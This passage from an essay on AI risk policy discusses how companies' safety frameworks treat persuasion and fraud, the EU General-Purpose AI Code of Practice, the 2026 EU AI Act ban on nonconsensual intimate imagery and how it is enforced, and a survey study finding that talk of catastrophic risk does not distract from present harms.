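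In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities that its framework tracks and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Monitoring is a sensible approach here because misuse of a persuasive model is easier to recognise after release. But the laws in California and Europe attach duties to frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million when it breaks its own published framework. When a company moves a harm from its framework to another process, people lose that legal protection against it unless a different law applies.

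*Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025) describes the method Anthropic uses for harms outside its framework for catastrophic risk. Staff consider physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, as well as impacts on individual autonomy. For each, they weigh how likely the harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether AI would cause it, and whether the company can do anything about it. For a model that could operate a computer, for example, they considered whether people might use it for bank fraud or phishing.

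Several of these factors match terms in the formula for the value of a test. The causal questions correspond to the AI-attributable share, and the question of what the company can do corresponds to the share of harm averted. Anthropic's catastrophic framework sets thresholds, but the company published no weights or thresholds with this method, so an outsider can't predict when a fraud risk would delay a release.

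Companies are also changing where they draw the line between catastrophic and everyday harm. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Meta's framework already includes large-scale fraud among its cybersecurity outcomes. Given these differences, the companies probably do not all share one theory of which harms matter.

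### Resilience instead of control over models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that testing models deserves so much effort. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or for phishing. The harm comes later, when someone sends the email to a victim and collects the money. They conclude that the main defences belong in email filters, browsers and the institutions that attackers target.

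They apply the same reasoning to catastrophes. They argue that keeping dangerous abilities in the hands of a few companies creates a single point of failure, because all the protection disappears if someone steals or copies the model. They prefer policies that help society absorb shocks from any source, such as a better early-warning system for disease, which helps against both natural and engineered pandemics. They also distrust probability estimates for unprecedented events, so they would not base a policy on figures like the Delphi panel's.

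Their phishing argument is strongest for a single message and weaker for an account's full history. A developer can see that one user has asked for two thousand emails, each from a different "bank official", which legitimate marketing would not require. Resilience also takes years to build, and it does little for victims of image abuse, who are helped more by a system that refuses to make the picture.

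### What the EU Code requires

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix lists broader harms to consider, including harm to fundamental rights. Assessments can therefore cover discrimination and intimate-image abuse if the developer judges them systemic.

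The AI Act limits the choice of what to cover by defining a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant effect that can spread at scale. Mass fraud by a persuasive model might qualify as harmful manipulation, the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. A nudify app built on an old image model would not be a systemic risk, since it needs no advanced ability.

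Discrimination caused the sharpest dispute. A December 2024 draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the next draft, in March 2025, made this optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that the change weakened what the law required. The argument for the change is that biased decisions mostly come from the employer's or hospital's own system, which other parts of the Act regulate. This assumes those parts are in force, but in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software.

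Companies made the opposite complaint, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Brundage and colleagues rate the Code as fully covering intentional misuse, and company policies and the California and New York laws as partly covering it. The Code's rating is generous if coverage means a duty to test, because signatories decide for themselves whether most everyday misuse counts as systemic.

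### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The EU has dealt with image abuse more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show them in sexually explicit activities.

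*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the conditions. A provider breaks the law if its system's purpose is to make such material, as with a nudify app. A provider of a general system also breaks it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse. An organisation that uses a system breaks the law only if it does so to make the material. The law firm Paul Weiss' memo *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the provider's duty in the same terms.

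Although the ban does not mention frontier assessment, it gives companies a strong reason to test. A provider can hardly know whether the outcome is reproducible without trying to produce it, and the result determines whether the product is legal. A test is therefore likely to change a decision. The ban also follows the severity weighting, because it has no minimum number of victims or dollars and applies even to a fake nude of one woman.

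Some of the images that provoked the ban may fall outside it. Many Grok users asked for pictures of women in bikinis, which do not obviously show intimate parts. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes, so a pupil who fakes a classmate's picture would be dealt with under criminal law.

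The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €140,000, which may not deter a company that can reopen under another name.

Enforcement started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudify apps off their services. Action by those companies may prevent more harm than any model test, because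 most users find such apps through an app store or a search engine.

Campaigners disagreed about the ban's design. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban into a law meant to simplify the Act, which already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. In April 2026, before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could reach too far into open-source AI. It wanted providers who take proper precautions to be exempt from liability when someone else misuses or breaks into their system. The final conditions partly address this, but regulators still have to decide which safeguards are adequate for a model that anyone can download and change.

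### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Some critics argue that focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits.

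Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about existential risk even after reading that AI might end humanity. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two, their concern about present harms should have fallen.

Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't test the effects of months of news coverage. They also don't test whether companies and legislators neglect everyday harms when they focus on catastrophic risk, which is the question that matters most for frontier assessment. A person can worry about two things at once, but a safety team with four weeks before a release can't spend the same week on both pathogens and fraud. Evidence of such neglect would have to come from budgets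 and staff numbers, which few developers publish. Those figures could show, for example, whether companies cut their fraud teams as they enlarged their teams for catastrophic risk.
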